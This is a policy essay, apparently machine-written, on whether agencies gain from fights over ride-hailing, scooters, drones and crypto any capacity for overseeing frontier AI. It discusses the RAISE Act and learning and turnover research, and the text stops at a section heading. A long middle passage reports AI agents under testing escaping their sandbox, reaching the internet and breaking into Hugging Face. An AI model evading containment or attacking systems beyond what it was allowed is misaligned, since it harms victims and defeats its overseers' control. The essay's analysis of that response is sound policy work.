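# Do low-stakes technology fights build regulatory capacity for high-stakes AI?

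## What regulatory capacity is and how one could tell whether it carries over

Regulatory capacity is a public agency's ability to make and enforce rules. Over the past fifteen years, agencies in the United States and elsewhere have relied heavily on this capacity, and perhaps added to it, in disputes over ride-hailing, electric scooters, drones and cryptocurrency. Some of those agencies now have to oversee advanced artificial intelligence. Whether the earlier disputes prepared them for it is an empirical question. An agency that has licensed cryptocurrency exchanges has at least dealt with a fast-moving industry and written rules for something that barely existed a decade before, but that experience helps only if it stayed in the agency and applies to AI.

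New York is the plainest case. Its Department of Financial Services supervises banks and insurers and has licensed cryptocurrency firms since 2015. In December 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), which covers frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The final version puts a new AI office inside the department and takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Wiley Rein's client alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The choice of department proves little by itself, because legislators may have wanted its crypto experience, its practice of charging the firms it supervises, or simply an agency that already existed.

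### The five parts of capacity

Lodge and Mennicken (2017) point out in *Capacity in regulation* that regulators with similar statutory powers perform rather differently, so capacity must depend on more than those powers. They add the amount and steadiness of funding, the number and technical skill of staff, the ability to obtain and process information, and legitimacy, meaning the powers that politicians, industry and the public will tolerate. The OECD's *Regulating for the future* similarly lists institutional frameworks, resourcing, skills and expertise. Together, these give capacity five parts: people, money, legal powers, information and political backing.

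An agency's people are its engineers, lawyers and inspectors, along with what they know. Money is its budget, and it matters a good deal whether a legislature approves it every year or regulated firms fund it through fees. Legal powers are the rights to license, demand documents, inspect, fine and forbid. Information is what the agency routinely receives, such as mandatory filings, incident reports and whistleblower tips. Political backing is the willingness of a mayor, governor or legislature to support an unpopular decision.

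An agency can have some of these and lack the rest. The US Bureau of Industry and Security enforces export controls on AI chips, a policy that often wins support from both parties in Congress. Yet Congress has not given the bureau enough money to enforce them, according to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The paper also predicts that fixed pay scales and slow hiring will keep AI experts out of government. It argues for private governance, so its examples may be selective.

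Headcount is also an unreliable measure of regulatory capacity. In *An Organisational Perspective on Regulatory Capacity Building in the EU*, Heims (2019) compares Latvia's financial regulator, with 124 staff, to Germany's, with about 3,200, but warns against inferring capacity from such numbers. A regulator's reputation among its peers and its actual performance matter too. Capacity may also differ between tasks within one regulator. A New York department, for example, could be very good at licensing crypto exchanges but have nobody who can interpret a model evaluation.

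Lodge and Mennicken sort the tasks into four abilities: analytical (diagnosing and forecasting trends), delivery (organising the regulatory process), oversight (monitoring and enforcement) and coordination (bringing other bodies together). A scooter permit scheme exercises delivery and oversight, but hardly any analysis. They also argue that capacity is likely to grow only in a fairly stable political and legal climate, where firms cannot undo each decision by appealing to politicians or litigating for years. Such appeals and lawsuits were typical of the four disputes below, so there is some reason to doubt, before looking at any agency, that they built much capacity.

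### Four technology waves

A technology wave is a period of dispute over a new technology. The first of the four began around 2012 with ride-hailing. Uber and Lyft let people carry passengers in their own cars, booked through a phone app, and often began service in a city before getting permission. The city taxi commissions and state utility commissions responsible for regulating them argued with the companies over whether they were taxi firms, over insurance and background checks for drivers, and over whether drivers were employees. The companies often took their case to state legislatures, many of which barred cities from making their own rules, a practice called preemption that recurs in every later wave.

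In 2017 and 2018, companies such as Bird and Lime put fleets of rental electric scooters on American sidewalks. Riders could unlock them by phone and leave them almost anywhere. City transport departments had to respond to disputes over blocked sidewalks, injuries, fleet sizes and whether companies should have to share trip data.

Small drones became cheap enough for hobbyists and businesses in the first half of the 2010s. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates US airspace, had to decide who could fly them, where, and whether owners should register, while states and cities wanted a say over what flew above them. *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage and Bryson, 2016) counted drone rules, along with rules for driverless cars, as a form of AI policy because some drones make decisions without a human. This is an early version of the idea that rules for one wave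 of technology bear on AI, though most drone rules concern where an aircraft flies and barely address how it makes decisions.

Cryptocurrency became a serious regulatory matter in about 2014. New York created a dedicated licence for crypto businesses. The federal fight, which is still going on, is over whether a token is a security or a commodity, which determines whether the Securities and Exchange Commission or the Commodity Futures Trading Commission regulates it. In September 2026 the commodities regulator sent a crypto proposal to the White House for review after a major bill stalled in the Senate, Law360 reported in *CFTC Sends Crypto Rules To White House After Bill Stalls*.

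These waves are low-stakes only in comparison with advanced AI. People died on scooters, and when the crypto exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, about $8 billion of its customers' money was missing, including some people's savings. The RAISE Act, in the text that the New York State Senate publishes, sets its threshold for catastrophic risk at more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident. FTX's losses would exceed that dollar threshold several times over. But the Act covers a different kind of incident: a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or grave crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's control. Such harms have no obvious upper limit, and a bankruptcy court can't return a share of what the victims lost.

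Regulators in the earlier fights mostly learned by letting something happen and then correcting it. A city that got its scooter rules wrong, for example, could rewrite them the following spring. The habit of correcting problems afterward may be a liability where regulators need to prevent the first failure.

### What a regulator of advanced AI has to do

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper whose 24 authors include some at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, describes three building blocks of regulation: a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting requirements that let regulators see what developers are doing, and a way to make companies comply. The paper also gives three reasons why regulation is hard: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, it is difficult to stop people misusing a model after release, and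 capabilities spread quickly from one developer to others.

The RAISE Act makes part of this routine. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the new office within 72 hours. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework. Normally every three months, they must send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

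Receiving these documents is easy enough, and a financial regulator has plenty of practice at it, but judging them is harder. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) recommends that governments begin with broad principles, such as requiring developers to reduce risks "to an acceptable level", and move to detailed rules as best practice emerges and regulators build capacity. This is sensible, since nobody can yet write good detailed rules. But the regulator needs more judgement to apply a broad principle than a detailed rule, and it has to exercise that judgement in its first years, when it has the least experience.

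Regulatory capacity also includes the ability to test AI systems. The RAISE Act relies on assessments by developers and any third parties they bring in. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) considers this insufficient and argues that regulators cannot audit companies effectively unless governments build more sophisticated evaluations of their own. How many people this takes is uncertain. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) looked at oversight in other industries and scaled the staffing to a US advanced-AI industry worth $25 billion. The medical device comparison gave 100 to 200 full-time staff, aviation gave 600 to 900, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants gave 1,250 to 2,000. Technical staff made up 70 to 90 percent of the total for medical devices and aviation. The estimates depend heavily on the industry chosen for comparison, and the AI industry has grown a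 great deal since. As an indication of the smallest workable scale, METR, a private organisation that tests frontier models almost only for the risks of autonomous action, employs 30 people, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026).

The remaining demand on regulators is speed. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents, most of them running on an unreleased research model, were taking a test of their hacking ability with the usual safeguards off. They found an unintended way to communicate, got onto the internet together and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Narayan (2026) recounts in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*. A break-in of this kind injures nobody, so if the RAISE Act had been in force, the duty to report would probably have depended on whether the agents used "deceptive techniques" against OpenAI and thereby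 showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. An official would have had to form a view on that within days, without evidence as easy to gather as a count of scooters on the street.

### Three links

The claim that low-stakes fights prepared governments for AI depends on three conditions. The fight must have created capacity, the agency must have kept that capacity until AI arrived (retention), and officials must use it on AI and find that it works (transfer). As an illustration, if each condition held in seven cases out of ten, independently of the others, all three would hold in about one case in three.

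Signs that a fight created capacity are fairly easy to find. They include larger staffs and budgets after the fight than before, new units, new statutory powers, new duties on companies to report, and court rulings in the agency's favor. But budgets also grow for unrelated reasons, so a rise is stronger evidence if a similar agency without the fight saw none.

To judge whether an agency has retained capacity, one can check whether the officials who wrote the crypto or drone rules still work there and in what posts, how long key posts stood vacant, whether the unit still exists, and whether anyone wrote down what it learned. Agencies' own claims are weak evidence of retention. In testimony to the state Assembly, the New York Department of Financial Services listed a start on "knowledge management" among its reforms, which shows that its leadership saw a need but not how much knowledge the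 department kept. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) gives its top mark for resources to policies with guaranteed long-term funding and plans to recruit, train and retain talent. Those criteria are reasonable, but they measure commitments rather than whether staff and knowledge were retained.

One sign of whether regulatory capacity carried over is where officials worked before. The first full-time hire at New York's AI office, deputy director Marc Gilman, came from a private AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The state attorney general, who will bring the larger penalty cases under the RAISE Act, chose Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in her economic justice division, to lead her new AI unit (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).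 An outside hire may be excellent, but the expertise is new to the state and did not come from an earlier fight. An AI office can therefore be competent even if no regulatory capacity carried over.

The other trace is a reusable regulatory tool, meaning a power, form, register, fee or reporting channel that officials built for one technology and apply to another. For example, Narayan proposes that states could share confidential AI safety reports over a platform that financial regulators already use. But a borrowed provision may come from another AI law. Much of the RAISE Act comes from California's 2025 AI law, which Hochul used as the base for rewriting the bill, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). This borrowing is not evidence that anything survived from the crypto years.

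Whether a borrowed tool works on AI is the hardest thing to observe. New York's law is not yet in force, so the evidence that would settle the question there does not yet exist.

### Four rival hypotheses

The simplest hypothesis is that capacity accumulates because each technology fight leaves an agency with more trained people, better powers and more confidence for the next. If so, people who worked on earlier fights should turn up in AI posts, and agencies with a long history of such fights should write better AI rules, and write them sooner, than agencies without one.

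Capacity may instead decay. Staff leave for industry or other posts, the budget returns to normal once the headlines stop, and the agency starts the next fight with roughly the capacity it had at the start of the last one. Signs of decay would include long vacancies, consultants hired to do what employees once did, and an agency repeating its own mistakes.

A third possibility is that capacity lasts but does not suit AI regulation. The regulator keeps its staff and powers, but they are suited to permits, fee collection and consumer complaints, while the AI job requires judging whether a company's safety evidence is sound. From outside this looks much like success, because forms go out on time and the register fills up. The problem appears only when somebody has to decide whether a risk assessment is wrong.

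The last hypothesis is that companies also learn from these fights, and may learn more than regulators do. They find out which legislators to approach, how to mobilise customers and when to seek preemption, and they can pay to keep the people who know these things. An agency could therefore gain capacity and still be weaker against the industry than before, which staffing records alone would not show. Testing this means counting lobbyists and campaign money as well as inspectors, and checking whether tactics from the ride-hailing fights reappear in the politics of AI.

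These hypotheses can all be true at once, of different agencies or of different parts of the same agency. For example, a department may lose its crypto lawyers but keep the licence they drafted.

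## What theories of policy learning predict

Political scientists and organisation theorists worked on these possibilities long before regulators had to deal with scooters or language models. They mostly studied disasters and manufacturing firms, so applying their theories to technology regulators takes some guesswork. The theories also differ on which of the three links (creation, retention or transfer) is likely to fail.

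### How an event turns into policy

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon asked why some problems reach the agenda, the set of problems officials are seriously working on at a given moment, while others are ignored. Kingdon thought that problems, ready-made solutions and the political mood mostly develop separately, and that policy changes when somebody joins them during a short window. A disaster can open the window. He called such a disaster a focusing event, but he also used the term for a symbol that catches on and for a policymaker's personal experience, which made the idea hard to test.

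Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, narrowed it. His 1997 definition, which DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues quote in *During Disaster* (2021), sets these conditions for a "potential" focusing event:

- The event is sudden. A plane crash comes without warning, and a hurricane with only a few days of it.
- It is relatively rare.
- It does harm or reveals the possibility of harm later, so a near miss can count.
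- The harm falls, or could fall, mainly on a definable place or "community of interest". The members of such a community may live far apart, as the customers of a failed crypto exchange do.
- Policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time, so officials get no head start in deciding how to present it.

Birkland says "potential" because nobody can tell in advance how much attention an event will attract. He looked for an event's effects over the two years after it.

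Attention from the press and politicians usually rises quickly after such an event. Groups that already wanted change argue that the event exposed a policy failure, and they propose the solution they favored before it. Their opponents try to delay action, because people start to notice what the solution would cost once the alarm fades. If officials respond by examining alternatives, the issue is properly on the agenda, and a law may follow. Learning is a further step, in which officials work out why the event happened and change policy to prevent a repeat.

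Congress can pass laws in response to a crisis without learning much from it. DeLeo and colleagues tested Birkland's conditions on COVID-19, which was rare and harmful but failed the others, because the United States had weeks of warning, the harm was worldwide, and health officials knew about the virus at least a week before the American public did. It still dominated the agenda. For each rise of one standard deviation in cases, about 1.7 million, they report almost 70 percent more entries in the *Congressional Record*. (If they used the standard form of their statistical model, the coefficient implies roughly a doubling.) Congress enacted eleven COVID-19 laws between March and August 2020, none of which aimed to prevent the next pandemic. The clearest sign of learning was a small one, when Congress loosened the rules of a federal loan programme after businesses complained.

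### What Birkland found across disasters

Birkland, in *After Disaster* (1997), compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that their effect on policy depended largely on who was ready to use them. After each earthquake, an organised community of scientists and engineers pressed for research and safer building. Hurricanes had no comparable community, and Congress mostly discussed relief money. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 ended a long deadlock and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which substantially changed how the United States prevents and responds to spills. Supporters and opponents of nuclear power were already entrenched before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, which gave them more to argue about but led to no comparable settlement.

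His second book, *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), looked for learning as well as attention in aviation security, earthquakes and hurricanes. Some of the better evidence of learning came from aviation security. The bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 in 1988 and the loss of TWA Flight 800 in 1996 had led to proposals that Congress could draw on when it rebuilt the system after September 11, 2001. The TWA crash turned out not to be a bombing, so an event can affect policy even when people misread it. Federal lawmakers learned less from hurricanes. Attention rose after each big storm and then went largely to recovery, while some of the more useful lessons, such as those about building codes, took hold in states such as Florida.

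School shootings are the clearest case of an issue that gets attention without leading to change. DeLeo and colleagues explain that on bitterly contested issues each camp fills the debate with its own account of the problem, partly to keep rivals off the agenda. They also warn that a new law isn't evidence of learning, since many laws give existing programmes more money without any assessment of whether they work.

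In a 2019 conference draft, *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Birkland calls his earlier account of learning "at best incomplete". His 1997 models measured how much people discussed an event but not what they said about it. He now argues that events can break deadlocks or speed up existing trends, but do not create new policies by themselves.

### Three kinds of learning

A changed law may prove little about what officials learned. Peter May's article *Policy Learning and Failure* (1992) distinguishes instrumental, social and political learning.

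In instrumental learning, officials find out whether a policy tool such as a permit, fee or inspection works, and adjust it. In a drone dispute, an aviation regulator might discover that few hobbyists register their aircraft, and simplify the form or move registration to the point of sale. In a crypto dispute, a licensing office might find that small firms can't afford its application process, and create a cheaper provisional licence.

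Social learning changes what people think the problem is. A city that has treated drones as small aircraft might come to see them as flying cameras and worry about privacy as much as collisions. A financial regulator might shift from asking whether a token is an investment to asking whether the exchange still has its customers' money.

Political learning is learning how to win policy fights. For example, drone makers learn to ask a legislature to override hostile cities, and a regulator learns to open its crypto campaign with a case that has sympathetic victims. May worried that this is easy to mistake for the other two kinds of learning. A rule can change because its supporters found better tactics, even if nobody understands the problem any better.

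The three kinds of learning probably transfer to AI to different degrees. A lesson about tools can transfer if the tool is general enough, as an incident form or a registration fee is. Most social lessons don't transfer, since understanding sidewalk clutter better doesn't help with model evaluations, though a broad one such as "the company holds the data we need" should. Political lessons transfer most easily, because many of the same legislators and lobbyists take part in each new dispute. That favours the hypothesis that companies gain more from these fights than agencies do, at least where companies keep their lobbyists longer than agencies keep their lawyers.

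### Prior knowledge as help and as hindrance

The most hopeful theory for regulators comes from business research. In *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued that a firm's research produces inventions and also leaves the firm able to recognise, understand and use what others discover. They called this ability absorptive capacity and held that it depends mostly on prior related knowledge. Someone who already writes software picks up a new programming language faster than someone who doesn't, and notices sooner when it is worth learning.

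Cohen and Levinthal added conditions that matter for government. Knowledge has to reach the people who can use it, so an organisation's absorptive capacity is more than the sum of what its employees know. A varied staff helps when nobody can tell where useful information will come from. Outside experts can only partly substitute for staff, because much of the useful knowledge is about how the organisation works and who in it knows what. They also argued that a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may later fail to recognise the signals that it should return, and never catch up.

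Cohen and Levinthal's evidence for absorptive capacity came from research on human memory and data on the research spending of American manufacturers. An agency has no competitors to punish it for falling behind, so it may take longer than a firm to notice that its absorptive capacity is declining.

How much prior knowledge helps depends on how closely it relates to the new problem. A crypto supervisor's knowledge of cybersecurity audits, software failures and founders who overpromise is relevant to supervising an AI developer, but not to judging whether a dangerous-capability test was fair.

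Barbara Levitt and James March gave a more pessimistic account in *Organizational Learning* (1988). When an organisation gets good results from a procedure, it uses the procedure more and becomes better at it. It then sees less reason to practise an alternative, even one that would serve it better in the long run. They called this a competency trap. Even a good routine can become a trap if it is familiar enough that people keep using it after the problem has changed.

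Suppose an examiner who has spent eight years reviewing crypto firms' compliance manuals receives an AI developer's safety framework that looks like one. The examiner checks that it has every required heading, that a senior officer signed it and that it came in on time. These checks are proper and the examiner does them well, but they don't test whether the safeguards would hold. This gap is hard to notice in AI because catastrophic failures are rare. Even after a bad review, the next year will usually pass without a catastrophe, and the agency will count that as success.

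### What each theory predicts for the three links

| Theory | Did the fight create capacity? | Did the agency keep it? | Does it work on AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focusing events | Seldom, unless the dispute included a sudden, visible failure | New laws last longer than attention does | Only a little; AI needs an event of its own |
| May's types of learning | Yes, mostly practical knowledge of tools | Yes, where staff turned it into rules, forms or procedures | General tools carry over, and political skills carry over best |
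| Absorptive capacity | Yes, if the agency's own staff did the technical work | Only while related experts stay and keep working in the field | Yes, where the subjects overlap |
| Competency trap | Yes | Yes, perhaps too well | Officials use it readily but on the wrong problem |

If most of an agency's crypto team now works on AI, that would be a good sign under Cohen and Levinthal's theory but a possible warning under Levitt and March's. Staffing records can't settle which it is. One would have to see how those people handle an unfamiliar case, for instance whether they ask developers questions that no crypto firm ever had to answer, or hire someone whose skills they lack.

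High turnover destroys absorptive capacity, but it can also free an agency from a trap, because newcomers don't have the old habits. So institutional amnesia, an organisation's loss of lessons from its own past, may harm an agency less where those lessons fit AI badly. This doesn't justify losing staff, because an agency that forgets everything has to relearn the useful lessons.

### Slow disputes and routine work

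Most events in the four technology waves would fail Birkland's test. Ride-hailing spread over several years, with no clear date on which it became a problem. Scooters came closer to passing, since a company could fill a downtown with them almost overnight, and the mayor and residents found out at the same time. But the harm was modest, and a city could end much of it by impounding the scooters.

FTX's 2022 collapse meets every condition of the definition. It happened within days, its customers were an obvious community of interest, and the public learned of it at the same time as most officials. Yet nearly four years later, a major crypto bill had still not passed the Senate. If even this event did not settle how the federal government would regulate crypto, slower and milder disputes are unlikely to have brought agencies the sudden increases in money and legal power that followed the *Exxon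 Valdez* spill.

However, agencies also learn from ordinary work. Kingdon named two other ways that problems reach officials: indicators, meaning statistics that track a problem, and feedback from existing programmes. DeLeo and colleagues cite research by O'Donovan (2017) suggesting that single events tend not to open policy windows, and that windows open as experience with a problem accumulates, sometimes in neighbouring places. A scooter permit office receives complaints every week and can see within months whether a new fleet limit worked, whereas a nuclear regulator has very few accidents to learn from.

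The reply seems right about creating capacity. An office that adjusts its permits every year probably becomes better at instrumental learning than one that acts only after disasters. Transfer to high-stakes AI is more doubtful. Learning from routine work requires small failures that are frequent, visible to the regulator and similar to the large failures it wants to prevent. It is uncertain how closely minor AI incidents resemble catastrophic ones, and the events of last July showed that developers may not have to report even fairly serious incidents.

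### The July 2026 incident as a focusing event

The July break-in at Hugging Face, by agents that OpenAI was testing, is a useful case for Birkland's conditions because it concerns AI itself.

The attack was sudden for the public, which learned of it when Hugging Face disclosed a breach on July 16 and OpenAI revealed on July 21 that its own agents were responsible. It was less sudden for OpenAI, which has acknowledged noticing irregular activity in May, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Hugging Face said the industry had been forecasting such a scenario, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

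The incident was also rare at first. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, call it the first known autonomous cyber incident carried out by systems not yet available to the public. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days. Those cases made it less rare, but if policy windows open through accumulated experience, they may have helped open one.

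The actual harm was limited and fell on one company, but it is unclear how far the feared harm could extend. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, told senators in September, "These are our warning shots," as Liu reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026). A warning shot meets Birkland's condition about revealing future harm, but it gives campaigners less material than an oil spill. Birkland credits pictures of oiled wildlife with much of the *Exxon Valdez*'s effect, and server logs don't provide similarly striking images.

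The incident fits the last condition least well. Most officials and the public seem to have learned of it at about the same time, although OpenAI has said it was in touch with law enforcement and has not said publicly when. The larger gap in timing was between the company and everyone else. Everyone in a city feels an earthquake, but a failure inside an AI laboratory becomes a focusing event only if the company, a victim or a whistleblower discloses it. In this case, the victim had noticed the intrusion.

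On balance, the incident was a reasonably good potential focusing event, and it drew a great deal of attention. Existing institutions handled the response, starting in California. The state's 2025 AI law, SB 53, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which takes the reports through its existing Cybersecurity Integration Center. On August 10, a Cal OES deputy director told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold".

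Commentators disagree about why. KQED reads the law as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think this exclusion arguably doesn't apply, because the test was not designed to provoke that behaviour. They see a harder obstacle in the requirement that an incident demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". New York and Illinois define the term identically, so three states share the gap. A legislature that copies another's law saves work, but it also copies any mistakes that nobody has had a chance to find. Arnold and Llerena would lower the threshold and let an agency adjust it by rule. They also want investigators to have powers to obtain details, since reports currently have to include little more than a date and a brief summary.

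California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation. OpenAI, which had opposed the state's first attempt at a frontier AI law, asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. By September 10 Governor Gavin Newsom had signed two more AI laws, which LaCasse describes in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to designate independent bodies to assess new frontier models by January 2028, and AB 1405 requires it to set up a register of AI auditors by January 2029.

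Neither idea was new in July. Lawmakers had introduced both bills in early 2025, and SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits and a kill switch. This fits Kingdon's view that solutions are often developed before the problem they are later attached to. It also suggests that an earlier fight left behind useful draft laws and legislators who understood them. But that fight was about AI, so it isn't evidence that fights over scooters or crypto have the same effect.

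The kill switch returned to Congress within two days of OpenAI's disclosure, in a House bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). In August, Democratic congressman Suhas Subramanyam sought to add rules on containing models to the proposed FRONTIER Act (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Bipartisan talks in the Senate had stalled by the end of September (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

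Those talks also show how hard it is to attribute legislation to one event. LaCasse cites sources who said the main motive for the senators' bill was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had warned about the race to build self-improving models. The July incident had also made the subject urgent.

A Senate subcommittee responsible for disaster management held its hearing on September 30. A day earlier, an advocacy group had sued OpenAI under California's existing computer-access law. Paul Ohm, a law professor who testified, said that negligence and product-liability law might also apply. But criminal statutes traditionally require proof of human intent, which is difficult when an autonomous system committed the act. This is a transfer problem, since an existing law that covers break-ins may still not work because its drafters assumed a human intruder.

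The White House preferred agreements to regulation. On September 29 it presented an executive order and an industry accord (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). Days later President Trump put Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton in charge of a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31 (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).

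Hardly any of the response went through the agencies that had handled the earlier technology fights. Emergency managers, prosecutors, intelligence officials and a general state administrative agency took the lead. New York, which put its AI office inside a financial regulator, is the main exception. A focusing event draws in whoever has authority over the kind of harm it reveals, here a security breach. An agency can therefore keep everything it learned from crypto or drones and still have no part in the response.

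In May's categories, the evidence so far is strongest for instrumental learning, such as auditors and registers, though much of it is still promises and scheduled dates. There are signs of social learning too. In 2024 eight members of Congress dismissed the concerns behind SB 1047 as "hypothetical". In November 2026 a new House caucus on AI safety, with seven Republicans among its 26 founders, cited the July breach as a reason to act, Smalley reports in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (2026).

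*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three substantial federal bills that were under consideration by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The strictest, the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after passage. If Congress had passed it in December 2026, those measures would have started in about June 2028, a month before the end of the two-year period in which Birkland looks for an event's effects.

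## Studies of staff turnover and institutional memory

Cohen and Levinthal's theory implies that expertise helps an agency only while the experts stay and keep working in their field. Researchers have measured how long staff stay and what organisations lose when they leave, though mostly in other settings: the US federal government as a whole, Brazilian town halls, ambulance companies and wartime shipyards. Their results give a rough expected rate of loss for judging whether a particular agency did better or worse than usual.

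Turnover occurs when people leave and others replace them, while a vacancy is a post without a permanent holder. During Donald Trump's first term, four people served as secretary of veterans affairs, confirmed or acting, yet the post was vacant for only about four months. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulates workplace safety, had one acting head and no confirmed head for the entire term.

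### Vacant posts at the top

More than 1,300 federal posts require nomination by the president and confirmation by the Senate. In *Do Vacancies Hurt Federal Agency Performance?* (2022), Piper and Lewis counted how many months each agency's top post lacked a confirmed holder between January 2017 and June 2020. The average was 17 months out of a possible 42. They compared those counts with a 2020 survey in which senior federal executives rated, from 1 to 5, how well their own agencies carried out their missions.

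Across 76 agencies, each additional year of vacancy was associated with a rating 0.07 to 0.13 points lower. Agencies that had no confirmed head at any point in the period scored up to about one standard deviation below agencies that always had one. The number of leaders who held the post made no clear difference.

Piper and Lewis attribute the effect mostly to short time horizons. Acting heads in their data served ten or eleven months on average, about half as long as confirmed ones. Someone who expects to leave within a year has little reason to start a five-year project, and career staff are reluctant to put much effort into plans that the next head may drop. Congress and outside groups also wait to see who gets the job. Executives in agencies with long vacancies were less likely to agree that their agency was investing for the future. An AI office under an acting head might therefore process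 its filings on time but keep putting off recruiting a testing team.

The evidence is limited. Only 9.1 percent of the executives completed the survey, and they rated their own agencies at a single point in time. Vacancy length on its own explained about 3 percent of the variation in ratings. Piper and Lewis calculate that an unmeasured factor would make the result statistically insignificant if it explained only about 5 percent of the remaining variation in both vacancies and performance, and they advise caution about the size of the effect.

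*Measuring the Impact of Appointee Vacancies on US Federal Agency Performance* (Richardson, Piper and Lewis, 2025), a follow-up, addresses the problem of self-assessment by using ratings of other agencies. The same survey had asked executives to rate the agencies they worked with most often, other than their own. The researchers adjusted the 4,555 ratings for harsh and generous raters. A year of vacancy was associated with a score 0.14 to 0.17 lower, where the standard deviation was 0.78. The result held when they dropped the agencies on which Democrats and Republicans disagreed.

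They also found that the damage came early in a vacancy and levelled off after about three years, perhaps because everyone had begun to treat the acting head as permanent. Each additional change of leader was associated with a slightly higher rating, so changing leaders seems to do less harm than leaving the post open.

Both papers include a result that bears more directly on retention. They control for the skill of each agency's workforce, as scored in a survey of federal executives in late 2014. In the earlier paper, that score had a correlation of 0.41 with performance in 2020, compared with -0.17 for months of vacancy. Agencies with skilled workforces under President Obama still tended to perform better more than five years later, under a different president. This is some of the better evidence that capacity lasts, although executives may partly have been repeating an agency's old reputation.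 The score also measures general skill, so the result isn't evidence that an agency kept what it learned about any one technology.

Vacancies have since become a larger problem. Senate-confirmed appointees were leaving in record numbers by July 2026, and the president was making historically few nominations, according to a Partnership for Public Service report that Newhouse (2026) describes in *Trump appointees confirmed by the Senate are exiting their jobs*.

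### Who leaves after an election

Most people who know how to write a drone rule or examine a crypto exchange are career officials, not political appointees. Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016), in *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government*, used the personnel records of 3.5 million federal employees outside the Defense Department from 1988 to 2011. They treated the last year a person appeared in the records as the year of departure, and compared departure rates in the first year of a new presidency with those in other years, controlling for factors such as age, occupation, agency and local unemployment.

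They found a rather stable workforce, with about 6.2 percent of employees leaving in an average year. The rate was 4.4 percent for grades 13 to 15 of the federal pay scale, which include many of the experienced specialists and managers, and 8.0 percent for the Senior Executive Service, the career managers just below the political appointees.

When a new president took office, departures among senior executives rose from about 7.7 to 9.3 percent, or roughly 110 extra people out of 7,000. Staff in grades 13 to 15 became slightly less likely to leave, possibly because departures above them opened up promotions. Senior executives were also more likely to leave liberal-leaning agencies under a Republican president and conservative-leaning agencies under a Democratic one. Departures were highest when a new president took office, the agency's leaning conflicted with the president's, and the president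 rarely mentioned the agency's subject. Under those conditions, the estimated share leaving over three years rose from about 20 to 26 percent.

The last of those conditions is relevant to technology regulators. People were less likely to leave an agency if the president's State of the Union address featured its subject. If the same is true of governors and mayors, a dispute over a new technology may help an agency keep its staff while the dispute is in the news, but staff may start to leave when politicians move on to other subjects. The agency's capacity would then decline between disputes even without budget cuts.

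These rates suggest that agencies don't lose their experts within a few years of every fight. But Bolton and colleagues measured departures from the federal government as a whole. A drone specialist who moves to an office that handles airport noise counts as having stayed, and the records often don't distinguish a transfer from a reorganisation. The data also end in 2011, before the first of the four waves, and exclude the city and state officials who handled scooters and ride-hailing.

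### Political turnover in Brazil

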